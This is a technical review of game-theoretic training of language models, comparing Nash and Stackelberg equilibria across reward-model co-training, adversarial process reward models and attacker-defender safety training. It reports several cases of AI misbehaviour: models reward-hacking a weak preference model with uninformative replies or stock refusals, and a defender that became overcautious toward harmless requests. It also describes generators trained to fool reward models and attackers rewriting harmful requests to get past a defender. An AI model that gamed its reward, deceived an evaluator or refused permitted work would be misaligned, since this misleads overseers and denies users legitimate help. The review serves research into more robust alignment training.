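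A larger test used an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and AlpacaEval 2.0, where GPT-4 compares a model's answers with those of a reference model. The length-adjusted win rate rose from 8.8% to 35.0% for the leader and 44.6% for the follower. But the follower was worse at following checkable instructions, where it scored 61.9% against the leader's 71.7%. The test did not include a Nash baseline at this model size.

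All the win rates for the small models come from the preference model used to train them, and that model was weak. On held-out data, it predicted the verbosity ratings with 78% accuracy and the other four qualities with 59% to 65%. A 1.5-billion-parameter version, trained with equal weight on both players, reached an 85% win rate against its starting model by answering every prompt with a short, uninformative request for more details. The smallest RLHF baseline collapsed into a stock refusal to discuss politics. A fixed preference model can therefore still lead to reward hacking, and neither equilibrium prevents it.

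### A generator that tries to fool a reward model

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (Juneja, Nathani and Wang, 2025) does train a reward model as one of the players. It is a *process reward model*, which judges each step of a solution and not just the final answer. Human labels for individual steps are expensive, and a fixed set of labelled mistakes doesn't prepare the model for new ones. The method therefore trains a generator to turn correct steps into wrong ones that look right, while the reward model learns to detect them.

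The reward model earns 1 for a correct verdict and −1 for a wrong one. The generator earns 1 if its step is wrong and the reward model accepts it, 0 if the reward model catches the mistake, and −1 if the step is still correct. A program decides whether the step is correct by comparing it with a reference solution. The two payoffs can add up to 0, 1 or −2, so the game is general-sum.

Juneja and colleagues call the Nash equilibrium the natural solution concept for such an adversarial contest. At equilibrium, neither the generator, which tries to disguise mistakes, nor the reward model, which tries to detect them, can gain by changing its strategy alone. Their theorem that an equilibrium exists assumes that each player has finitely many actions and may randomise over them, which is a mild assumption for text of limited length. They note that the theorem doesn't show that any single set of network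 weights reaches the equilibrium, and they don't claim to have found it.

Their second theorem is about convergence and has to assume much more, namely that the game is *strongly monotone*. This roughly means that when both players follow their gradients, they are always pulled towards the equilibrium. Juneja and colleagues infer this from the KL penalty and an entropy bonus, which make each player's payoff strongly concave in its own policy. In a general-sum game, however, that concavity doesn't guarantee strong monotonicity. Suppose two players choose numbers x and y and have the payoffs −x²/2 + 2xy and −y²/2 + 2xy. Each payoff is strongly concave in the player's own number, and the only Nash equilibrium is at zero. But at x = y = 1, both gradients are +1, so both players move further from zero. A strong enough penalty would prevent this, but it would also keep both models close to where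 they started.

In the experiments, both players were 8-billion-parameter Llama models, and the finished reward model guided four larger language models through five sets of mathematics problems. Juneja and colleagues report an average gain of 3.4 percentage points over the best rival process reward model, but a plain average of the benchmark scores they list gives a gain of about 2.3 points. The reward model also worked well when they froze it and used it to train another language model.

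The experiments support adversarial training more than Nash as a target, since none of the rival methods trained the same two players with one of them leading. The reward model also accepted a proof that applied a test for alternating series to a series that doesn't alternate, a kind of mistake that Juneja and colleagues suspect the generator rarely makes. A reward model can be at equilibrium with its generator and still miss errors that the generator never makes.

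### An attacker and a defender

Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, train a language model to resist people who try to trick it. In their method, AdvGame, an attacker rewrites harmful and harmless requests, and a defender answers them. The defender should help with harmless requests and steer harmful ones towards safe information. The attacker tries to make the defender confuse the two.

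Developers usually train attacker and defender models in turns. They find attacks on the current defender, train it against them, and repeat. Paulus and colleagues consider this inefficient and possibly unstable, so they update both models in the same loop. They aim for a Nash equilibrium, which they see as reflecting how each side adapts to the other over time.

They also reject the zero-sum version of the game. If the attacker earned the negative of the defender's reward, it could win by making the defender write gibberish, which is neither helpful nor safe. Instead, they reward the attacker when the defender helps with a harmful request or deflects a harmless one. The two players have separate weights because a model that can write good attacks is unsafe to deploy as a defender.

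The argument for a unique Nash equilibrium works backwards from the defender's reply. It assumes that each policy can set its probabilities separately for every input, and that KL penalties give each player a single best policy. The defender's best reply to a prompt does not depend on how often the attacker sends that prompt, so the defender has the same best policy whatever the attacker does. The attacker then has one best policy against that policy. The resulting pair is therefore also a Stackelberg equilibrium with the attacker as leader.

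That argument assumes the defender can see the original request, because the best reply in the theorem depends on it. But the trained defender sees only the rewritten prompt. Suppose an attacker rewrites a harmful request and a harmless one into the same ambiguous prompt. The defender's best reply then depends on how often that prompt began as a harmful request, which the attacker controls. The defender's policy therefore can't be worked out separately from the attacker's, and it may matter who leads.

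The results are still strong. On HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests disguised by known attacks, the share that succeeded fell from 31.6% to 4.7% for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and from 25.0% to 7.4% for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. A rival method, which used a zero-sum game and one shared model, lowered the shares to 16.8% and 14.9%. General knowledge scores hardly changed. The main drawback was that the Llama model became too cautious on one test, where the share of harmless requests it helped with fell from 98.8% to 69.9%.

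Further tests on Qwen changed one part of the method at a time. When the attacker was trained only to produce the correct output format, the success rate of attacks barely rose on HarmBench, from 4.7% to 5.1%, but nearly doubled on another test, from 8.5% to 16.6%. The rates rose more, to 14.1% and 30.8%, when the judge scored responses one at a time instead of comparing pairs. They rose to 19.9% and 49.5% when the players generated their training examples with their latest weights instead of a moving average. Much of the improvement therefore came from comparing pairs and averaging weights, which a Stackelberg method could also do.

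### What favours each concept

A Nash equilibrium is the better target when the players are interchangeable, the payoffs are constant-sum and neither player sees the other's answer before writing its own. The order of commitment then doesn't change the payoff a policy can guarantee, so anticipating the other player's reply is extra work with no benefit. These conditions fit a language model that has to give one good answer to a varied population, provided that its judge is accurate enough to stay fixed.

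A Nash equilibrium is also the more realistic prediction when nobody can hold a leader to its commitment. But the fact that training stays at a Nash equilibrium is not a reason to aim for one. In the page-length example, true utility fell when ordinary training drifted to the Nash point.

A Stackelberg equilibrium becomes more attractive when the follower's reply depends on the leader's policy and affects the leader's payoff. Co-training is the clearest case, if the leader's objective is close to what people want.

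Safety training may fit the Stackelberg model better than AdvGame's choice of Nash suggests. Developers release a defender, and attackers can then study it for as long as they like, which makes the defender the leader. Paulus and colleagues in effect test this situation by running new attacks against the finished model. Against the Qwen defender, two methods that write readable attacks succeeded 7.2% and 10.0% of the time. A third, which uses unreadable strings that the training did not target, succeeded 25.3% of the time. A defender trained as leader would be optimized to perform well after attackers had adapted in this way.

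When the second player sees the actual answer, the choice between the Nash and Stackelberg equilibria depends on what the developer will deploy. If the model will give a single answer, the Nash policy has the better guarantee against rivals that can't see that answer. If users will ask for revisions, the follower is the useful policy, and its ability to improve on the leader's answer matters more than the leader's 40% in the voting cycle.

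The two concepts can also apply to different parts of the same system. Two policies might be trained against each other toward a Nash equilibrium under the current preference model, while developers periodically refit that model to the winning responses. If refitting changes the model's preferences much, the policies again affect the preference model in a way that ordinary training ignores. Developers could check this by comparing the old and new preference models on the same pairs of responses. If the two models nearly always agree, the policies have little change to anticipate.

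## How is a Stackelberg equilibrium computed, and do training runs reach one?

To train a leader, researchers either estimate the slope of the follower's reply, which takes extra computation, or leave the slope out and train the follower faster than the leader. The page-length example is a convenient test because we already know that the policy writes 1.78 pages at the Stackelberg equilibrium and 3.2 at the Nash equilibrium. As before, the policy is the leader, with payoff J(θ, φ), and the reward model is the follower, which minimises its loss L(θ, φ).

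### Four ways to update the leader

*Implicit differentiation* uses the slope derived earlier from the second derivatives of L. Developers fit the reward model until its loss stops falling, then move the policy by

θ ← θ + α · (∇_θ J − M H⁻¹ ∇_φ J)

Here α is the step size, H is the Hessian (the matrix of second derivatives of L with respect to φ), and M holds the mixed derivatives with respect to θ and φ. For a large reward model, H is too big to store, but software can solve H v = ∇_φ J step by step using only products of H with a vector. Each product takes a few times as much compute as an ordinary gradient. Solving it takes more steps when the loss is nearly flat in some directions, so developers often add a constant to the diagonal of H. This *damping* also weakens the steering term. In the page example, a constant as large as H would halve it.

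The method assumes that the follower has a single best reply, which changes smoothly with θ. *Principled Penalty-based Methods for Bilevel Reinforcement Learning and RLHF* (Shen, Yang and Chen, 2024) points out that the usual justification for this assumption fails when the follower is a policy trained by reinforcement learning, because the policy's objective is not convex. The follower is such a policy when the reward model leads.

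*Unrolling* makes the follower's training part of the leader's payoff. The reward model takes K gradient steps,

φₖ₊₁ = φₖ − η · ∇_φ L(θ, φₖ)

and the policy follows the derivative of J(θ, φ_K) with respect to θ, traced back through all K steps. Software has to keep or recompute every intermediate version of the reward model. With a billion parameters at two bytes each, ten stored versions take 20 gigabytes.

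Unrolling too few steps underestimates the reply. Suppose each step in the page example closes half the gap between the current rate and its best fit. Then one step from a fitted reward model captures half of the steering term, and three steps capture seven eighths. A single step amounts to replacing H⁻¹ with the step size η, which is close to what the first-order correction of Gauthier and colleagues does.

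*Penalty methods* let the reward model depart from its best response, but charge for it. They maximise, over θ and φ together,

J(θ, φ) − λ · (L(θ, φ) − the lowest loss possible at θ)

Each round has three steps:

1. Fit a separate copy of the reward model, φ̂, to the current policy's responses as well as possible.
2. Move the main copy by φ ← φ + α · (∇_φ J − λ ∇_φ L(θ, φ)).
3. Move the policy by θ ← θ + α · (∇_θ J − λ (∇_θ L(θ, φ) − ∇_θ L(θ, φ̂))).

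The difference between the two copies recovers the steering term without second derivatives. The main copy's parameters shift from the best fit by about H⁻¹∇_φ J/λ, in a direction that raises the policy's score. This shift changes ∇_θ L slightly, and multiplying the change by −λ gives the steering term. In the page example, the policy settles at 1.78 pages for any positive λ, while the main copy scores the policy's answers too high by 1/λ. In most problems the policy also has a small error, which shrinks as λ grows.

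Shen and colleagues adapt this method to followers trained by reinforcement learning and prove that it converges. One of their penalties is the gap between the follower's expected return and the highest expected return it could get. Guaranteeing a gap below δ requires λ to grow in proportion to 1/δ, and the number of iterations grows slightly faster than λ. Making the guaranteed gap ten times smaller therefore takes at least ten times as many iterations.

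*Two-timescale training* leaves out the steering term:

θ ← θ + α · ∇_θ J

φ ← φ − β · ∇_φ L

The reward model, as the follower, has a step size β much larger than the policy's step size α, so it stays near its best response while the policy changes slowly. This takes little more compute than ordinary co-training.

| Method | Share of the steering term | Main extra cost | Pages in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
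| Implicit differentiation | All | Full refit and many Hessian products | 1.78 |
| Penalty, any λ | All | A second reward model, refitted each round | 1.78 |
| Unrolling, three steps | Seven eighths | Three stored versions of the reward model | 1.88 |
| Unrolling, one step | Half | One stored version | 2.29 |
| Two-timescale | None | More frequent reward model updates | 3.20 |

### Why a fast follower is not enough

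Two-timescale training stops only where ∇_θ J and ∇_φ L are both zero. These are the first-order conditions for a Nash equilibrium, and neither depends on the step sizes. Updating the reward model faster can affect whether training converges and the path it takes, but it can't move the stationary point. In the page example, training with a thousand reward model updates for every policy update would still lead to 3.2 pages.

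Rajeswaran and colleagues write that the key to solving a Stackelberg game is for the follower to learn very quickly and the leader slowly. They drop the steering term as an approximation, citing the success of this approach in other areas, including generative adversarial networks (GANs). Dropping the term is harmless in the standard GAN game because that game is zero-sum, and in a zero-sum game the term vanishes once the follower has reached a smooth interior best reply. But Rajeswaran and colleagues' own game is general-sum, so the GAN example doesn't justify dropping the term there.

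*Reward-Estimated Hypergradient for Bilevel Reinforcement Learning with Black-Box Follower* (Kusaka, Kudo and colleagues, 2026) uses a game with three states to show the harm the omission can do. The leader earns 1 whenever the follower moves from state 0 to state 1. The follower earns 1 if it continues to state 2. At state 1, the leader can force the follower back to state 0, which makes the follower lose 1 but lets the leader earn another 1 when the follower moves to state 1 again.

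The follower learned a new best response to every version of the leader's policy, which is almost as fast as a follower can adapt. A leader that ignored its influence on the follower still learned to force the follower back nearly every time. The follower then avoided state 1, and the leader lost its reward. When the leader's gradient included this influence, the leader learned to let the follower pass and received far more reward.

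### When the follower's reward is unknown

Estimating the steering term normally requires knowing the follower's objective. Kusaka and colleagues' method, RE-HG, is for a leader that can only observe the follower's behaviour. It uses inverse reinforcement learning to infer the follower's reward from that behaviour, then computes the leader's gradient from the inferred reward.

Many rewards explain the same behaviour. Suppose a game gives an extra 5 points for entering a room and subtracts 5 for leaving it. If later rewards aren't discounted, the best route through the building stays the same, so you can't detect the bonus by watching the route. But the bonus changes how valuable being in that room seems, and the steering term depends on these values. Choosing arbitrarily among the candidate rewards therefore introduces an arbitrary error into the leader's gradient.

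RE-HG uses the leader's updates to narrow the follower's possible rewards. Each update changes the environment that the follower faces, and only rewards consistent with its behaviour in every environment remain possible. Kusaka and colleagues prove that if the environments vary enough, only the true reward remains, up to a constant that doesn't affect the gradient. The proof assumes that the follower always best responds and that its reward is a weighted sum of known features. The leader also needs a model or simulator of the environment.

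In a task of heating a building with eight zones, RE-HG did better than a leader that knew the true reward and computed its gradient exactly. The exact gradient was dominated by very large values and led to a poor local optimum, while the estimated reward was smoother. Kusaka and colleagues stress that RE-HG's gradient was not more accurate. Knowing the steering term exactly therefore doesn't ensure that training finds the equilibrium.

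Developers who co-train a policy and a reward model don't have this problem, because they choose both objectives. They would have it if a released language model were the leader and outside attackers were the followers, though attackers are unlikely to fit the assumptions.

### Local equilibria

Because gradient training makes small changes, theorists have defined versions of the Stackelberg equilibrium that consider only nearby alternatives. For zero-sum games, Jin, Netrapalli and Jordan proposed the *local minimax point*. The leader chooses x to lower an objective f, and the follower chooses y to raise it. A pair (x\*, y\*) is a local minimax point if the follower can't raise f by switching to any y near y\*, and the leader can't lower f with a small change in x once the follower has adjusted. The follower may adjust only within a distance that shrinks to zero as the leader's change does.

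If x and y are single numbers and both partial derivatives are zero, it is enough that

f_yy < 0 and f_xx − f_xy² / f_yy > 0

where the subscripts denote second derivatives. The earlier function −x² + 5xy − y² meets this test at (0, 0), because f_yy is −2 and the second expression is −2 + 12.5 = 10.5.

Whether training can reach this point depends on the players' relative speeds. When both take very small gradient steps, the pair moves away from (0, 0) if the leader is faster, circles it if their speeds are equal, and converges to it if the follower is faster. Jin and colleagues prove a general version of this. As the follower's speed advantage grows without limit, the points where such training can stably settle are the local minimax points, apart from some degenerate cases where f has no curvature in some direction of y. The theorem doesn't guarantee that training will settle.

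Gradient training may not stay at the leader's best commitment. Suppose the leader chooses x between −1 and 1, the follower chooses y between −2π and 2π, and the objective is f(x, y) = 0.2xy − cos y. The leader's best choice is x = 0, and the follower's best replies are then π and −π. At either reply, f has a nonzero slope in x, so gradient training would move the leader away from x = 0.

Fiez, Chasnov and Ratliff defined the *differential Stackelberg equilibrium*, which also covers general-sum games. It is a point where the leader's total derivative and the follower's partial derivative are both zero, the leader's payoff curves downwards along the path of the follower's replies, and the follower's loss curves upwards in its own parameters. In the page example, the leader's payoff along that path is 4θ − 1.125θ², which has zero slope and curves downwards at 1.78 pages. At the Nash point of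 3.2 pages, the slope is −3.2, so that point is not a differential Stackelberg equilibrium.

In Fiez and colleagues' algorithm, the leader follows the total derivative while the follower either best responds or takes faster gradient steps (the two-timescale version). They prove that in zero-sum games, every stable resting point is a differential Stackelberg equilibrium when the follower best responds. For general-sum games, they prove only that the two-timescale version reaches the neighbourhood of a stable equilibrium with high probability if training starts close enough to it. Their algorithm needs both the steering term and the difference in speeds.

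### Two policies that look for a judge's mistakes

Formenti, Agrawal and Garg (2026), in *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?*, prove that an algorithm converges to an exact Stackelberg equilibrium, and then train language models with a version of it. Their aim is to improve a preference model. Two policies search for pairs of responses that the model ranks wrongly, so that people can label those pairs.

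Nobody can tell during training which rankings are wrong, so the method uses disagreement among five preference models as a substitute. Each model is trained on different data and predicts which response people would prefer, and the payoff u is the variance of the five predictions. The leader answers a prompt. The follower sees the answer, as in Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback, and writes an alternative intended to make the models disagree. The leader tries to write answers on which the models will agree whatever the alternative is.

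Each player has a KL penalty, with weights τ_L and τ_F, and the same function with both penalties included gives one player's gain and the other's loss. The unique equilibrium has an exact formula:

ω\*(y′ | x, y) = ω_ref(y′ | x, y) · exp(u(x, y, y′)/τ_F) / Z_F(x, y)

π\*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · Z_F(x, y)^(−τ_F/τ_L) / Z_L(x)

Z_F and Z_L make the probabilities add up to one. The follower ω\* assigns more probability to alternatives that cause disagreement. Z_F(x, y) is large when such alternatives to the answer y are readily available to the follower, and the leader π\* assigns less probability to those answers.

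For example, suppose the leader can write answer A or B, and the follower has two possible replies to each. The reference policies choose evenly between the options, and both penalty weights are 0.1. The replies to A cause disagreement of 0 and 0.1, and the replies to B cause disagreement of 0 and 0.3. The follower then chooses the more divisive reply 73% of the time after A and 95% of the time after B. Z_F is 1.86 for A and 10.54 for B, so the leader writes A 85% of the time.

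Adding up Z_F over every possible response is impossible for real text, so Formenti and colleagues propose an algorithm, SMIDA, that approaches the equilibrium in small steps:

1. For every answer, compute the follower's current average payoff minus its penalty. This is the leader's cost for that answer.
2. Blend the leader's policy with its reference policy, and lower the probability of costly answers.
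3. Blend the follower's policy with its reference policy in the same way, and raise the probability of divisive replies.

With step sizes η_L and η_F, the theorem requires

0 < η_L τ_L < η_F τ_F ≤ 1

After t rounds, the KL divergence from the equilibrium is then at most a constant times (1 − η_L τ_L)ᵗ for the leader and (1 − η_F τ_F)ᵗ for the follower. This is called linear convergence because each bound shrinks by a fixed factor each round. If η_L τ_L is 0.1 and η_F τ_F is 0.2, the leader's bound falls below a tenth of its initial value after 22 rounds and the follower's after 11. As with Nash-MD, the guarantee covers the latest policies and not just an average of past ones. It also resolves a question that Pásztor and colleagues left open, because their game is the special case in which u is the probability that people prefer the follower's response.

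The theorem is strong because the game is unusually easy. The follower's best reply to an answer doesn't depend on how often the leader writes that answer, so the follower approaches a fixed target. The proof also shows that the equilibrium is a saddle point, and therefore a Nash equilibrium of the same game. In co-training, the reward model's best fit changes as the policy changes, and the game is general-sum, so neither property carries over.

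#### What happened with language models

The theorem covers policies that store a separate probability for every response. For language models, Formenti and colleagues use policy gradients, with Qwen2.5 models of 1.5 billion parameters as both players. In early runs, training was very sensitive to the two learning rates and often became unstable. Starting with a low rate, the usual remedy, did not fix this, so they also started both players at the same rate. Over the first 50 of 500 steps, the leader's learning rate rose from 0.000001 to 0.000008, while the follower's rose to 2.5 times the leader's.

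A large language model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, stood in for human judgement. On held-out pairs, disagreement among the ensemble's members was a useful but imperfect sign of error. The ensemble agreed with DeepSeek on 92.0% of the tenth of pairs where its members disagreed least, and on 59.4% of the tenth where they disagreed most.

The next table compares the trained and untrained players on new prompts. "High disagreement" means a level that only a tenth of the untrained players' pairs reach, and the percentages are shares of all pairs.

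| | Untrained players | Trained players |
|---|---|---|
| Average variance | 0.0051 | 0.0139 |
| High disagreement | 10.0% | 33.7% |
| High disagreement and wrongly ranked | 4.4% | 9.6% |
| Wrongly ranked | 34.3% | 19.4% |

Training more than doubled the share of pairs that were both flagged and wrongly ranked, but it nearly halved the share of wrongly ranked pairs overall. Someone who labelled 100 flagged pairs from the trained players would find about 30 errors, compared with about 44 in 100 flagged pairs from the untrained players and about 34 in 100 random pairs from them. Generating more text with the untrained players and labelling the flagged pairs would therefore find more errors per label, which matters because labels cost more than generated text. The trained players' errors could still be more useful for retraining the judge, but Formenti and colleagues did not test this.

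The training had some side benefits. DeepSeek chose the leader's answers over those of a policy trained with Nash learning 54.9% of the time, although the leader was trained only to avoid disagreement. A follower trained against a leader that was also learning followed instructions better, meeting every checkable requirement in 35.1% of prompts, compared with 28.3% for a follower trained against a fixed leader.

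On a fixed set of pairs, closeness of the ensemble's average prediction to 50% was a better sign of error than the variance of its predictions. But it would fail as a payoff, because the follower could get the maximum score by copying the leader's answer.

### When the follower only roughly best responds

A real reward model never fits perfectly, and the error matters more when the model's reply can change sharply. In the page example, an error of 0.1 in the rate changes the policy's payoff at the Stackelberg point by only 0.18. The effect can be larger in the game of plain and padded answers, where the policy's best commitment is to pad half its answers. This leaves the reward model indifferent between a generous and a sceptical reply, but the policy's payoff is 2.5 if the reply is generous and only 0.5 if it is sceptical.

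This fragility is typical of finite games. Bulinski, White and Nguyen (2026), in *Pure or Unstable*, call a commitment *unstable* if the follower has another best response that leaves the leader worse off. They prove that if both players' payoffs are drawn at random from a continuous distribution, then with probability one the leader has a unique best commitment, which is either a stable single action or an unstable mixture. A mixture can be optimal only where the follower is about to switch to another response, since otherwise the leader could gain by shifting the probabilities a little further. Zero-sum games are an exception because all of the follower's best responses give the leader the same payoff.

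*Robust Stackelberg Equilibria* (Gan, Han and colleagues, 2023) proposes a more cautious target, the δ-robust Stackelberg equilibrium. The follower may choose any action whose payoff is less than δ below its best, and the leader prepares for whichever of these is worst for the leader. The leader doesn't need to know why the follower falls short, so the definition covers both poor optimisation and mistaken beliefs about the follower's payoffs.

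In the game of plain and padded answers, the generous setting beats the sceptical one by 4p − 2 when a share p of the policy's answers are plain. If δ is 0.2, the policy has to raise p from 0.50 to 0.55 to rule out the sceptical setting. This lowers its payoff from 2.5 to 2.45 but prevents a drop to 0.5.

Gan and colleagues prove that such an equilibrium exists for every positive δ. They also bound the leader's loss using the *inducibility gap* Δ, the largest margin by which the leader can make any chosen follower action better than all the others. If payoffs are scaled to lie between 0 and 1 and δ is smaller than Δ, the leader loses at most δ/Δ compared with the ordinary Stackelberg equilibrium. The ordinary commitment can be found quickly by solving a series of linear programs, but even closely approximating the robust one is NP-hard, so the time needed probably grows very quickly with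 the size of the game.

Both papers study games with finitely many actions. A reward model whose parameters shift smoothly with the policy may not have such boundaries. It would behave more like the finite games if retraining could produce any of several very different reward models that fit the data about equally well.

### How to check a training run

A flat training curve is weak evidence of a Stackelberg equilibrium, since training also flattens at a Nash equilibrium. Farnia and Ozdaglar's test for GANs freezes one player and keeps training the other to see whether it improves. This test doesn't reliably identify a Stackelberg equilibrium either, because the leader at one can usually still improve while the follower is frozen.

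A better check starts with developers holding the policy fixed and training the reward model further on new labelled responses. If its loss on held-out responses barely falls, the reward model, as the follower, is close to the best response that this training method can find. Developers can then make several small changes to the policy, refit the reward model after each, and compare the policy's payoffs. At a local Stackelberg equilibrium, none of the changes should raise the payoff after refitting.

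The table applies this to the page example. It gives the policy's payoff after a change of 0.2 pages.

| Starting point | Reward model | Shorter | No change | Longer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.20 pages | Frozen | 1.275 | 1.280 | 1.275 |
| 3.20 pages | Refitted | 1.875 | 1.280 | 0.595 |
| 1.78 pages | Frozen | 3.195 | 3.556 | 3.906 |
| 1.78 pages | Refitted | 3.511 | 3.556 | 3.511 |

With a frozen reward model, 3.2 pages looks like the best length nearby. Refitting the reward model shows that shorter answers would have a much higher payoff, and that 1.78 pages is a local optimum. A language model has far too many parameters to test every direction, but developers could test the direction of the estimated steering term and some earlier versions of the policy. Each test requires refitting the reward model once.

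Rajeswaran and colleagues suggest tracking progress with the leader's loss, a form of the same idea that takes less computation. This works only if developers measure the loss after the follower has adapted. Measured this way, the loss can get worse under two-timescale training, as it does when the answers lengthen from 1.78 to 3.2 pages.

The language-model experiments don't establish that training reached an equilibrium. Gauthier and colleagues and Pásztor and colleagues compared the finished policies' answers. Formenti and colleagues measured disagreement and errors in the trained players' responses, but not the players' distance from the equilibrium. The rate in their theorem doesn't apply directly to these runs, because it uses a step size for probabilities, while the runs used a learning rate for network weights. Even if it did apply, 500 steps would hardly reduce the theorem's bound,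 because the leader's final learning rate multiplied by its penalty weight of 0.0005 is only 4 × 10⁻⁹.

Their game would allow a simple test of the trained follower. For each of the leader's answers, developers could sample 100 replies from the untrained follower and keep the one that causes the most disagreement. This selection method is a possible follower policy, and its KL penalty would be less than 0.002, compared with the trained players' average disagreement of 0.056. If it caused at least 0.002 more disagreement than the trained follower, the trained follower would not be at its best response.
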